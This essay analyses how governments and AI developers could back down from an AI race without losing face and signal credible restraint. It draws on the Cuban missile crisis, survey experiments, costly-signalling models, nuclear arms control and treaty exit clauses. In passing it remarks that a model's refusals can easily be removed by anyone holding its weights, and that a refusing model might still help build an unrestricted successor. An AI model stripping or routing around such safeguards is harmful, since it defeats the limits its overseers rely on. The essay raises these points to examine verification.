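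Several Soviet ships stopped or turned back on 24 October, and the next day the American navy let a Soviet tanker through after it identified itself. The first ship the navy boarded, on 26 October, was a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. Boarding it let Kennedy show that he meant to enforce the quarantine without sending armed Americans onto a Soviet vessel.

On the same day, Khrushchev suggested in a private letter that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, in which he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were obsolete, and Kennedy told his advisers that most people would think the trade fair. But Turkey was an ally, and a public trade would have suggested that America gave up its allies' defences under threat.

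Kennedy replied to the terms of the first letter. He offered to lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion if the Soviet Union removed its weapons under UN supervision. He referred to the second letter only vaguely, mentioning "other armaments" as a subject for later talks. Because Kennedy had neither accepted nor rejected the second letter's demand about Turkey, Khrushchev could drop it without a public defeat on that point.

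Khrushchev had said that the missiles were there to protect Cuba, so Kennedy's pledge not to invade let him announce that Cuba was safe and that he had achieved his goal. The pledge was weaker than it sounded, because Kennedy had made it conditional on inspections that Fidel Castro refused to allow, and the American and Soviet governments never signed a formal agreement.

That evening Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert told him that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, but that Moscow must never present this as part of a deal.

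Kennedy also had a third-party proposal in reserve. Dean Rusk, who had been his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that he had dictated a statement for the UN secretary-general to issue, proposing that both sides withdraw their missiles from Cuba and Turkey. A former UN official at Columbia University held the text and waited for a signal from Washington. The statement would have let Kennedy accept a request from the UN instead of a demand from Moscow. He never sent the signal, because Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would remove the missiles.

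Historians disagree about how much the secret promise mattered. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, found that before Dobrynin's report arrived, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues he was ready to withdraw. If so, the promise made his retreat easier to bear but did not cause it, and the blockade and the non-invasion pledge mattered more.

### What the secrecy cost

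Only about nine American officials knew of the promise to remove the Jupiter missiles, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. When Khrushchev tried to put the understanding in writing, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. In December 1962 a magazine article based on White House sources quoted an official saying that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, had "wanted a Munich." Stevenson had proposed a trade much like the one President Kennedy secretly made.

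The Jupiter missiles had left Turkey by the end of April 1963, and the US government described their removal as modernisation. In 1988 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, confirmed that Kennedy had secretly promised the Soviets he would remove them. Bundy admitted that the secrecy had misled colleagues, successors and allies into thinking that firmness alone had been enough. A year later Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen acknowledged that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis to hide how explicit the promise was.

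For a quarter of a century, American leaders could conclude from the Cuban missile crisis that a president who refuses to compromise will win. Johnson had this misleading example when he made the main decisions to escalate in Vietnam, because he did not know that Kennedy had compromised. It is hard to say how much this affected his choices.

The secrecy also protected only Kennedy. Khrushchev retreated in public, but almost nobody knew what he had received in return. Castro was furious, China accused Moscow of capitulating, and Khrushchev's colleagues counted Cuba among his failures when they removed him in October 1964. A secret concession can make a settlement more humiliating for the rival who receives it, because he has to pretend that he got less than he did.

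### The EP-3 collision

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan without permission, and China detained its 24 crew members. China accused the Americans of turning into the fighter and demanded a full apology. The United States blamed Wang's aggressive flying and refused to apologise, but it wanted the crew back.

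Over the next ten days, American officials moved from expressing regret to saying they were sorry. On 11 April the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave China's foreign minister a letter in English. Prueher wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not say who had caused the collision but agreed to a meeting to discuss it. The crew flew home the next day.

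Chinese state media translated "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi*, which expresses deep regret or apology, and reported that the Americans had apologised. The phrase is softer than *daoqian*, the formal apology Beijing had originally demanded. American officials told the public at home that they had expressed sorrow and accepted no blame. Each government knew how the other was describing the letter, and neither let the difference delay the crew's release.

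The letter's ambiguity worked because it concerned blame. Both sides knew exactly what each had to do next, and American officials could confirm the crew's release by counting 24 people getting off a plane. The letter did not settle whether American surveillance flights near China were legitimate, and the flights resumed in May. The EP-3 was returned in July, disassembled, aboard a Russian cargo aircraft. China then asked for about $1 million in expenses and rejected an American offer of $34,567.

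### Which excuses the public accepts

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they may still worry about nationalist anger if they back down. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) tested how leaders might reduce that anger. In a 2015 survey experiment, Chinese respondents read about a conflict with Japan in which their leader made concessions. A baseline group read no justification, while the others read that the leader had used one of five strategies.

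Four of these strategies raised approval above the baseline: pledging economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, citing the harm conflict would do to the country's development, and accepting UN mediation. The fifth, backing down in response to American military threats, lowered approval, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains China's leaders, American threats meant to make them back down may make it harder for them to do so.

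A Japanese experiment shows how large such effects can be. Nguyen Cao, in *To war or not to war* (2025), asked 1,905 voters to imagine that China had occupied one of the disputed islands and that Japan's government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. One group read no explanation, and 21% of its members approved. Five other groups each read one explanation:

| Government's explanation | Change in approval | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
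|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.52 |
| China would impose economic sanctions | +1 point | −0.45 |
| The UN would mediate | +14 points | −0.14 |
| China was threatening war | +15 points | −0.17 |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | +17 points | −0.07 |
| Japan would take China to an international court | +21 points | 0.08 |

All the differences except the one for economic sanctions were statistically significant. Going to court may have done best because it let the government pursue its claim by other means, and because many Japanese people think their legal case is strong. Even so, only about 42% approved of the government that went to court. The experiment had no group in which Japan fought for the island, so it measures how much approval each excuse recovers but not how much the government lost by retreating.

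An earlier exit seems easier to defend. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024) ran a similar experiment in which China provoked Japan but took no territory. By Nguyen Cao's account, about 45% of respondents approved of backing down without explanation, and about 60% approved if the UN mediated. In his own experiment, where the island was lost, the figures were 21% and 35%. The loss of the island is the most obvious difference between the two studies, but it may not explain the whole gap, because their samples and scenarios also differed.

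The Chinese and Japanese results on threats seem to conflict. Chinese respondents punished a leader who yielded to American military threats, while Japanese respondents were more forgiving of one who backed down to avoid war with China. Japan's strong anti-war sentiment may partly explain this. The source of the threat may matter too, because the United States was an outsider intervening in a dispute between China and Japan. Either way, a government cannot assume that its threats will give the other side's leader a useful excuse for backing down.

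In 2025 and 2026, China put economic pressure on Japan to make Prime Minister Takaichi retract her remarks about Taiwan, and Japanese businesses that relied on Chinese tourists suffered. The Strategist's *Beijing pressured Japan over Taiwan. It only strengthened Tokyo’s resolve* recounts that Japanese officials offered no apology or concession and did not even reframe what she had said. Takaichi then won a landslide in an election on 8 February 2026. CSIS's *Takaichi Landslide Shows Limits of Chinese Economic Coercion* argues that when a democratic public recognises coercion, backing down often becomes politically impossible for its leaders.

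Takaichi probably had other reasons to hold out besides saving face. The Strategist points out that Japan's wider economy remained resilient and that retreating would have hurt its alliances. But the episode fits an experimental finding by Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang that provocation can harden a target's resolve, possibly because people care about honour, revenge and reputation.

### Tough talk, milder action and claims of victory

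A leader's words before a retreat also affect how the public receives it. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China, one about a hypothetical dispute and one that reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague, empty threats. This may help explain why, as NBR observes, China tends to accompany its retreats with heavy rhetoric.

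Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when the government presented restraint as a way to succeed later. But the same message could alarm a rival. If Beijing told its citizens that it was holding back now to prevail in ten years, American officials would have good reason to doubt that the restraint would last.

Leaders who have made a clear threat often replace it with a milder action. Erik Lin-Greenberg calls this "backing up" in *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), and gives the example of a leader who threatens military force and then imposes sanctions. Earlier experiments had mostly compared carrying out a threat with doing nothing. Lin-Greenberg found that substituting a milder policy reduces the audience cost of backing down. The favourable reactions to sanctions in China and to a court case in Japan are consistent with this finding.

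Both sides can also try to claim victory. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page describes an experiment that Quek and John Koo ran in China during the trade war with the United States. They found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of de-escalation by presenting it as a win. But an American claim of victory could undermine the Chinese one, even when the United States was the side backing down.

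Simultaneous steps are hard to arrange when the two sides disagree about who should deliver first. *The Problem of Sanctions Relief*, a working paper, reports survey experiments in China and the United States about a possible trade deal. Chinese respondents were more willing to approve of their government's concessions if the United States lifted sanctions immediately. American respondents wanted to keep the sanctions until China had delivered what it promised. Each public therefore preferred the order that put the risk on the other country. Splitting the deal into small exchanges could help, because neither government would have to trust the other with much at once.

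All these devices work better at home than abroad. In an experiment by Kohama and his co-authors, strategies that reduced the political damage at home from backing down generally did nothing to repair the country's reputation with the other side. A prime minister may persuade her own voters that a UN proposal was a success, while the rival's public still thinks she gave way.

Face-saving devices can also make threats less convincing, as critics of visible exits fear. Suppose a leader would lose 20 points of approval by abandoning a threat, but a mediator's proposal would win back 15 of them. A rival who expects the mediator to appear has less reason to believe her threat. A leader who relies on threats to deter an attack might therefore prefer to have no mediator. But without one, if the rival doesn't yield, she must choose between fighting and losing the full 20 points.

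### Which devices would work in AI

A developer can slow down without anyone outside the company noticing, and so without losing face, but then its rivals have no reason to slow down in return. Kennedy could keep voters from learning that he had promised to remove the 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and the Soviet government could still check that he did it because the missiles stood at known sites. American pilots likewise counted the Soviet missiles on the decks of ships leaving Cuba. If a president privately promised that an American company would delay a training run for six months, Chinese officials would have nothing comparable to count.

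The secret would also be harder to keep. Kennedy needed only a handful of people to make his promise, but hundreds of engineers might notice the cancellation of a large training run, and any of them could talk to a reporter or join a competitor. The president would then look dishonest as well as weak. If nobody talked, other governments might wrongly conclude that refusing to compromise had won the contest, as happened after Cuba.

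Ambiguous wording seems more promising if it is limited to motives and blame. Developers can already speak of "pacing," which sounds less like defeat than "pause" does. A joint statement by Washington and Beijing could leave open whether American companies slowed down because China asked or because their own tests worried them. The statement would have to specify which training runs it covered, since each side would otherwise interpret the limit in its own favour.

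Third-party proposals have the best experimental support, because UN mediation helped leaders' standing with both the Chinese and the Japanese public. In AI, a panel of scientists from several countries could propose a common limit, so that neither government would be accepting the other's terms. A chief executive could similarly use an outside evaluator, by telling investors that the company was following a safety recommendation and had not fallen behind. Investors would believe this more readily if the evaluator had made similar recommendations to competitors.

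A milder policy that saves face helps only if it also deals with the danger. A developer that had promised investors a new model could release it to a few customers instead of cancelling it, but this would not help if the main risk came from using the model inside the company to build its successor. A government that had threatened to sabotage a rival's data centre could restrict chip sales instead. Its voters would see that it had acted, though the rival might see the restrictions as another attempt to hold it back.

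The two governments might be able to redefine their goals without contradicting each other. Washington could claim that it had secured the lead in the most capable models, while Beijing could claim success in its existing priority of spreading AI through industry. Quek and Koo found a problem when both governments made the same claim. Different claims might conflict less, but nobody appears to have tested this.

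None of these experiments involved AI. People may care less about a postponed training run than about a lost island, which would make backing down easier. But Hall's account of the Senkaku dispute shows that politics can turn something of little practical value into a national symbol. Leaders who call AI a contest for national greatness make it more likely that AI will become one too.

Governments and developers could also prepare an exit before they need it, as Kennedy did when he had the UN statement written while he still hoped to avoid using it. A government could agree with a respected scientific body on the wording of a request for both sides to slow down, and keep it ready in case a test result or an accident frightened them both.

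## Showing restraint that a rival can believe

A government that finds a dignified way to stop still has to convince its rival that it has stopped, or the rival will keep racing. A promise does little to help, because a government that planned to keep racing would make the same promise.

Suppose two neighbours share a well that is running low, and each promises to stop watering the lawn. Either could still water at night. But if one hands over his only hose, the other has good reason to believe him. Handing it over loses him almost nothing if he meant to keep his promise, but he couldn't carry out a plan to cheat without it. Scholars of international relations call a bare promise cheap talk and an action like handing over the hose a costly signal.

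### What a signal has to cost

A convincing signal of restraint requires a government to give up more than an aggressive government would gain by deceiving its rival, but less than a restrained government would gain by being believed. Suppose a government considers scrapping some bombers to show that it wants to end an arms race. A restrained government would gain 30 from being believed, mostly by spending less on weapons. An aggressive one would gain 20 by catching its rival off guard. Scrapping bombers worth 25 would be convincing, because a restrained government would come out 5 ahead and an aggressive one would lose 5. If the bombers were worth 15, either kind of government would scrap them and the rival would learn nothing. If they were worth 35, neither kind would scrap them.

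If an aggressive government would gain more from being believed than a restrained one, a sacrifice can only distinguish them if the aggressive government loses more by making it. Suppose being believed is worth 30 to the restrained government and 60 to the aggressive one. A sacrifice that took the same amount from both would have to exceed 60 to deter the aggressive government, which is far more than the restrained government would give up. But bombers suited to a surprise attack might be worth 10 to a government that never meant to attack and 70 to one that did. Scrapping them would leave the restrained government 20 better off and the aggressive one 10 worse off.

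A signal can also help without proving that a government is restrained. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is restrained, and that 90% of restrained governments would make a certain sacrifice, compared with 30% of aggressive ones. After seeing the sacrifice, the rival should be 75% confident that the government is restrained (0.45 ÷ 0.60). In the first trust dilemma described earlier, a state needed to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint, so this signal would be enough to change its choice.

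### Four signals from a country that might win outright

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this theory to the most difficult case in AI, in which the United States may gain a decisive strategic advantage and a rival may attack first to prevent it. They call using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and they define restraint as deciding not to trample anyone even when it would be easy. The United States would therefore keep its lead and try to make it less frightening.

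In the model, the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The United States sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival.

The model uses symbols, but its results can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose each country would lose 30 in a war. If the United States trampled the rival, the rival would lose 100, while the United States would gain 50 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Peace is worth zero to both countries. The rival should then attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is more than 30%.

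| Signal | When the United States pays | AI example | Does it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it tramples | Public rules that tell government AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Buying equipment for research on making models obey those rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying the researchers year after year | No |
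| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it holds back | AI chips placed in another country as a deposit | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack. A restrained United States gains 30 from being believed because it avoids a war. An aggressive one gains the same 30 plus another 50 from trampling, for a total of 80, so it would outspend the restrained government. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest add that developers want obedient models anyway, so a rival can learn little about American intentions from spending on them.

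If the United States instead tied its hands with a penalty of 60, an aggressive government would lose 10 by trampling, so it would hold back. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of government it faced, but it wouldn't need to. Tying hands would reveal intentions only if an aggressive government feared leaving its advantage unused even more than it feared war, and the penalty was large enough. Such a government would refuse to bind itself, which would show the rival that it was aggressive.

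It is hard to see where a penalty of that size would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and other governments could do little to punish a country that dominated them. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, but the law would have to be worded to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A 2014 war powers bill might not have covered such a strike, because it defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week.

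A deposit can make restraint believable without relying on anyone's disapproval. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked or coerced anyone. Because it would never need to take the chips back, it couldn't wait for their return before attacking. But a deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The United States might also retake the chips by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

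Intentions can also change. Even if the rival is certain that today's president is restrained, it should attack if it sees more than a 30% chance that a successor will trample it. A large enough penalty or deposit would bind the successor too, which is another reason to prefer these signals to evidence of good character.

Patell and Guest also consider making trampling impossible instead of discouraging it, for example with AI models that always refuse to help with it. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. A model that did refuse might still help build a successor without the same limits, or make ordinary scientific discoveries that lead to new weapons.

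The problem becomes easier if the rival has doubts about the whole scenario, because American signals then don't have to prove that the United States is harmless. Suppose the rival sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get one, and a 60% chance that Washington would then trample the rival. Multiplying these gives a 38% risk, and the rival should attack. If American signals cut the last figure to 40%, the risk falls to 26% and the rival should wait.

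Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from this restraint by avoiding a war, even if a critic might call it a concession to an adversary. They add that the country sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. A stronger objection is that restraint could have side effects. For example, a new American rule on AI-designed weapons could reassure Beijing but also suggest that Washington expected to have such weapons soon.

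Slowing down could be a more informative signal than any of the four, because an aggressive government would lose more by it than a restrained one. A restrained country might lose 5 units of business from a six-month delay, while a country that hoped to dominate its rivals could lose those 5 and another 40 as its lead shrank. But slowing down also makes a country more vulnerable.

### Osgood's graduated steps

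The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed limiting that exposure by starting small. His 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* set out a method known as GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction), which he described as an arms race in reverse.

A government using GRIT publicly announces a modest step, invites its rival to respond in some form, and then carries out the step without waiting for an agreement. If the rival responds, the next step can be riskier; otherwise, the government keeps taking small steps for a considerable time. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes Osgood's other rules. The steps should come from different fields, such as science and trade as well as weapons, and the rival shouldn't be able to predict the next one. They must also be sincere, because Osgood thought both allies and enemies would soon notice if they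 weren't.

In theory, a series of small steps can convince a rival that a government is restrained. Suppose a restrained government would take each step with 90% probability and an aggressive one with 60%. A rival that starts 50% confident that the government is restrained should be 60% confident after one step and 77% after three. But this calculation assumes that each step provides independent evidence. Bidgood, an arms control scholar who favours the method, cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that the temptation to cheat grows as the stakes rise. An aggressive government could take all the small steps to win trust, then cheat on a large one. Osgood may have seen this danger, since a longer list of criteria he published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first.

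### Kennedy's test suspension in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

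Russia Matters notes that the two governments consulted informally before each of their reciprocal steps in this period but did not negotiate or verify the details. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example." The test suspension needed no inspectors because other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from a distance. Underground tests were easier to confuse with earthquakes. By early 1963, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered at most three. The treaty avoided this disagreement by leaving underground tests legal, and each superpower went on to conduct hundreds of them.

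The sequence looks like GRIT, but it is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Russia Matters says that Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas, and Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers. But one of the listed copies came from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and its presence doesn't show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said many years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

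The suspension may not have caused the treaty either. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a test ban. Fallout worried the public in many countries, the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to seek better relations with the West. The steps also required little sacrifice. Clinton St. Quarterly observes that neither side gave up anything that would rule out future options. According to the theory of costly signals, such steps should have done little to persuade anyone. They may have mainly helped two governments that already wanted a treaty to finish one quickly.

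The exchange of gestures had begun to stall by the autumn of 1963. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist who studied the episode, thought it had succeeded too well for Washington's comfort. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, an election was approaching, and the Soviets had started offering initiatives of their own. The United States then had to respond to proposals it had not chosen or let the new goodwill fade. A government that starts with small unilateral steps can't fully control what its rival, its allies and its own public will expect next.

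### A Soviet test halt that America ignored

The United States did not join another test suspension. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985 and kept renewing the halt until a US test in February 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) counts more than 20 US tests in those 19 months.

President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests." Some American officials believed that Moscow had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before the halt. The United States was still developing a new generation of weapons, so a joint halt would have set its program back more than the Soviet one. Officials also remembered that Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly resumed three years later. Gorbachev had told Reagan privately only a day before announcing the halt publicly, which made the offer look like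 propaganda.

If a country stops just after finishing the work it had planned, its rival can reasonably conclude that it gave up nothing by stopping. A developer that announced a pause in training the week after completing its largest model would raise the same suspicion.

The Soviet halt also gives some support to the warning that unilateral restraint invites exploitation, although the Soviets could resume testing whenever they chose. It did help revive talks about testing. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out a joint experiment in monitoring tests in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited testing.

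### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

One of the boldest exchanges of unilateral steps came in the last months of the Soviet Union. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would give up or withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. He said it would do so whether or not the Soviets followed, but he listed steps he hoped they would take. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced steps of his own.

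| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched ones | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles |
| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines | Do the same |
| Bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles | Take those already due for retirement off alert | Take 503 off alert, 134 of them with multiple warheads, and retire three submarines with 48 launchers |
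| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev also promised to stop nuclear tests for a year. Bush announced a further round of measures on 28 January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, responded the next day.

The two governments never put the cuts in short-range weapons into a treaty, and no inspectors checked them. Western estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal differed by thousands of warheads, so outsiders could not work out how many remained. American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises.

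Bush and Gorbachev had strong reasons to make these cuts that had little to do with signalling. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev for three days in a failed coup, and Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Both governments were short of money. The American federal deficit had reached $200 billion, and a Soviet official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Each country had largely completed its latest round of nuclear modernisation. The American navy already wanted to take nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships, and pressure was building within NATO to withdraw short-range weapons from Europe.

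*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) gives a less generous reading of American policy in these years, arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the language of strategic stability to reshape the nuclear balance in America's favour. This could still involve real restraint, since a country can give up weapons it no longer needs while protecting the areas where it is ahead. But a rival then has good reason to look at which weapons the country keeps.

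The 1991 withdrawals do not fit Osgood's method closely. Bush began with a very large step, and he had Gorbachev briefed privately before surprising everyone else. The two leaders also already trusted each other. They had signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons in July 1991 and had worked together after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Bidgood and Revill conclude that rivals need a fair amount of trust before they will read such signals correctly. If so, unilateral steps may not work well when trust is low, which is when governments most need them.

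Yet the withdrawals reduced one danger regardless of the motives behind them. A mutinous officer can't seize a dismantled nuclear shell, even if the government dismantled it only to save money. A developer that slowed down for commercial reasons would likewise give safety researchers more time, whether or not its competitors learned anything about its motives.

### Why checking is hard to accept

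The test suspensions were easy to observe, and the withdrawals of 1991 relied on trust. A government that can't easily observe a rival's restraint or take it on trust may need inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections are the main obstacle to arms control because they reveal more than whether a country is keeping its word.

Monitoring an agreement must make cheating risky enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting country would do better to attack or build more weapons than to keep the deal. Suppose a country that cheated on a limit for training AI models would gain 40 points if nobody noticed and lose 60 if inspectors caught it. Cheating would be worthwhile unless the chance of detection was at least 40%. Reading a data centre's electricity meter might catch 20% of violations, while visits to the machine rooms would catch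 50%. If those visits exposed only a few trade secrets, the inspected country could accept them. If they also showed a rival how to disable the site, no level of access would satisfy both governments.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance. But the model assumes that a country can allow enough monitoring to make cheating certain to be noticed. This was plausible for factories and missile bases, but it is less clear for AI, where even someone with a complete copy of a model may misjudge what it can do.

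Iraq is a troubling example of restraint that a rival did not believe. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, whose access could have endangered Saddam Hussein. The office that hid weapons work also protected him, and his palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI developer that refused inspectors to protect its methods might also look guilty.

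Some weapons are also easier to monitor than others. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections might have helped, but Britain feared that they would reveal how few weapons it had, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos.

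The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s, American negotiators had demanded inspections at any time and place, but they later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides eventually settled for more limited visits, with a sensor outside a Soviet missile factory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that used neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The detector let inspectors check for the banned missile without learning how the permitted one worked.

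The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes their explanation important if it is right, but the figure does not show how much of the spending was due to the problem of inspections. Other obstacles clearly matter too. Vaynman's later book, as described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political upheaval at home can make arms control possible, which fits the months after the Soviet coup.

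### Which AI signals a rival could check

Rivals can watch some kinds of AI restraint from a distance, but usually not the kinds that would tell them most.

| Signal | What a rival could see from outside | What a full check could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a data centre | Whether building work has stopped | Plans for other sites |
| Moving chips to a third country | The chips, with the host's help | What their owner uses them for |
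| Withdrawing a model from sale | Whether customers can still use it | More capable models inside the company |
| Delaying a training run | Almost nothing | Code, data and model designs |
| Telling models to respect sovereignty | The published rules | Weights and training methods |

Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and take a long time to build, but the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. A government that doubted OpenAI's announcements of its pauses in 2026, for example, could not have settled the question by satellite. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the wider dilemma that states may want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. A ban on large data centres would be easy to check, but it would also stop much ordinary business.

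According to Patell and Guest, a rival could rely on American restraint only if it knew that the AI systems it had heard of could not or would not help to trample it, and that there were no other powerful systems. Testing the known systems isn't enough, because anyone with a model's weights can easily make it stop refusing certain requests. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking most of the large computing sites in the United States, and those records would be very useful to a government planning sabotage.

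AI also lacks a good equivalent of the neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. Researchers can examine an AI model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive. A meter that recorded only how much computing a site had used would be closer to the neutron detector. It could support a limit on the size of training runs without exposing code, though it would miss progress from better algorithms.

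Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could make inspections easier to accept. The first is a third party that reports only whether a country is complying, a role that embedded evaluators might play between companies. Both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence shows why a government might not. The second is better sensors, which would let countries see more without entering each other's buildings. The third is openness, because open societies are easier to monitor. A free press covers American developers, and staff move between them. China is less open, and outsiders can't learn about its developers' private models from the weights they publish.

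Governments could begin with restraint that outsiders can already see, such as postponing a very large data centre, and move on to training limits if the rival responded. This approach resembles Osgood's and would suit two countries at a similar stage, when Bidgood and Revill think reciprocal steps are best taken. But a country that is behind may see a postponed American data centre as a chance to catch up, and China may have less to postpone.

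Bidgood and Revill also advise governments that want a response to choose steps that are difficult to reverse. This advice has a drawback for off-ramps, because a developer that destroyed its chips would prove that it had stopped but could not start again if its competitor cheated. Leaving the chips idle in another country would be less convincing, but the developer could get them back.

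## Agreements designed to be suspended or undone

A government risks less by stopping its AI projects if it can restart them when a rival cheats, and an agreement can protect that option. Calling an agreement "reversible" can mean either that it reverses a build-up, so its members give up something they already have, or that its members can leave it.

Suppose two ferry companies on the same route agree to cut their fleets from six boats each to four. If each sells two boats, they have reversed the build-up, and a company that changes its mind will need months to buy replacements. If each instead moors two boats and may sail them again after a week's notice, either company can leave the agreement easily, but they have only paused the build-up.

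These two goals conflict. The more thoroughly an agreement reverses a build-up, the more a member loses if it complies and the others don't.

### Why a way out makes states readier to sign

The legal scholar Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, because it limits what a state can lose if a treaty turns out badly. Suppose a ten-year limit on warships is worth 10 a year to a government if all goes well, but −30 a year if an outside power starts building. If there is a 30% chance that the outside power builds, the expected value of signing for the full ten years is 70 − 90 = −20, so the government refuses. If it can leave after one bad year, the expected value is 70 − 9 = 61.

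States may also prefer an agreement that expires. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them. The greater this uncertainty, the more likely they are to choose a short term and renegotiate. The model fits AI well, since neither the United States nor China can know which of them a limit on training would hurt more in three years.

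An easy exit can also make an agreement fragile. Helfer points out that members may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Those who expect others to leave have less reason to spend money on complying. He thinks exit clauses can still support more ambitious commitments. But *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* models the chance of exit as depending on the depth of cooperation, and finds that states should aim for less cooperation when exit is possible.

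Averell Schmidt examined the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdraws from one, its former partners ratify fewer agreements with it. Still, withdrawal is a normal part of treaty practice. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, although they involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties.

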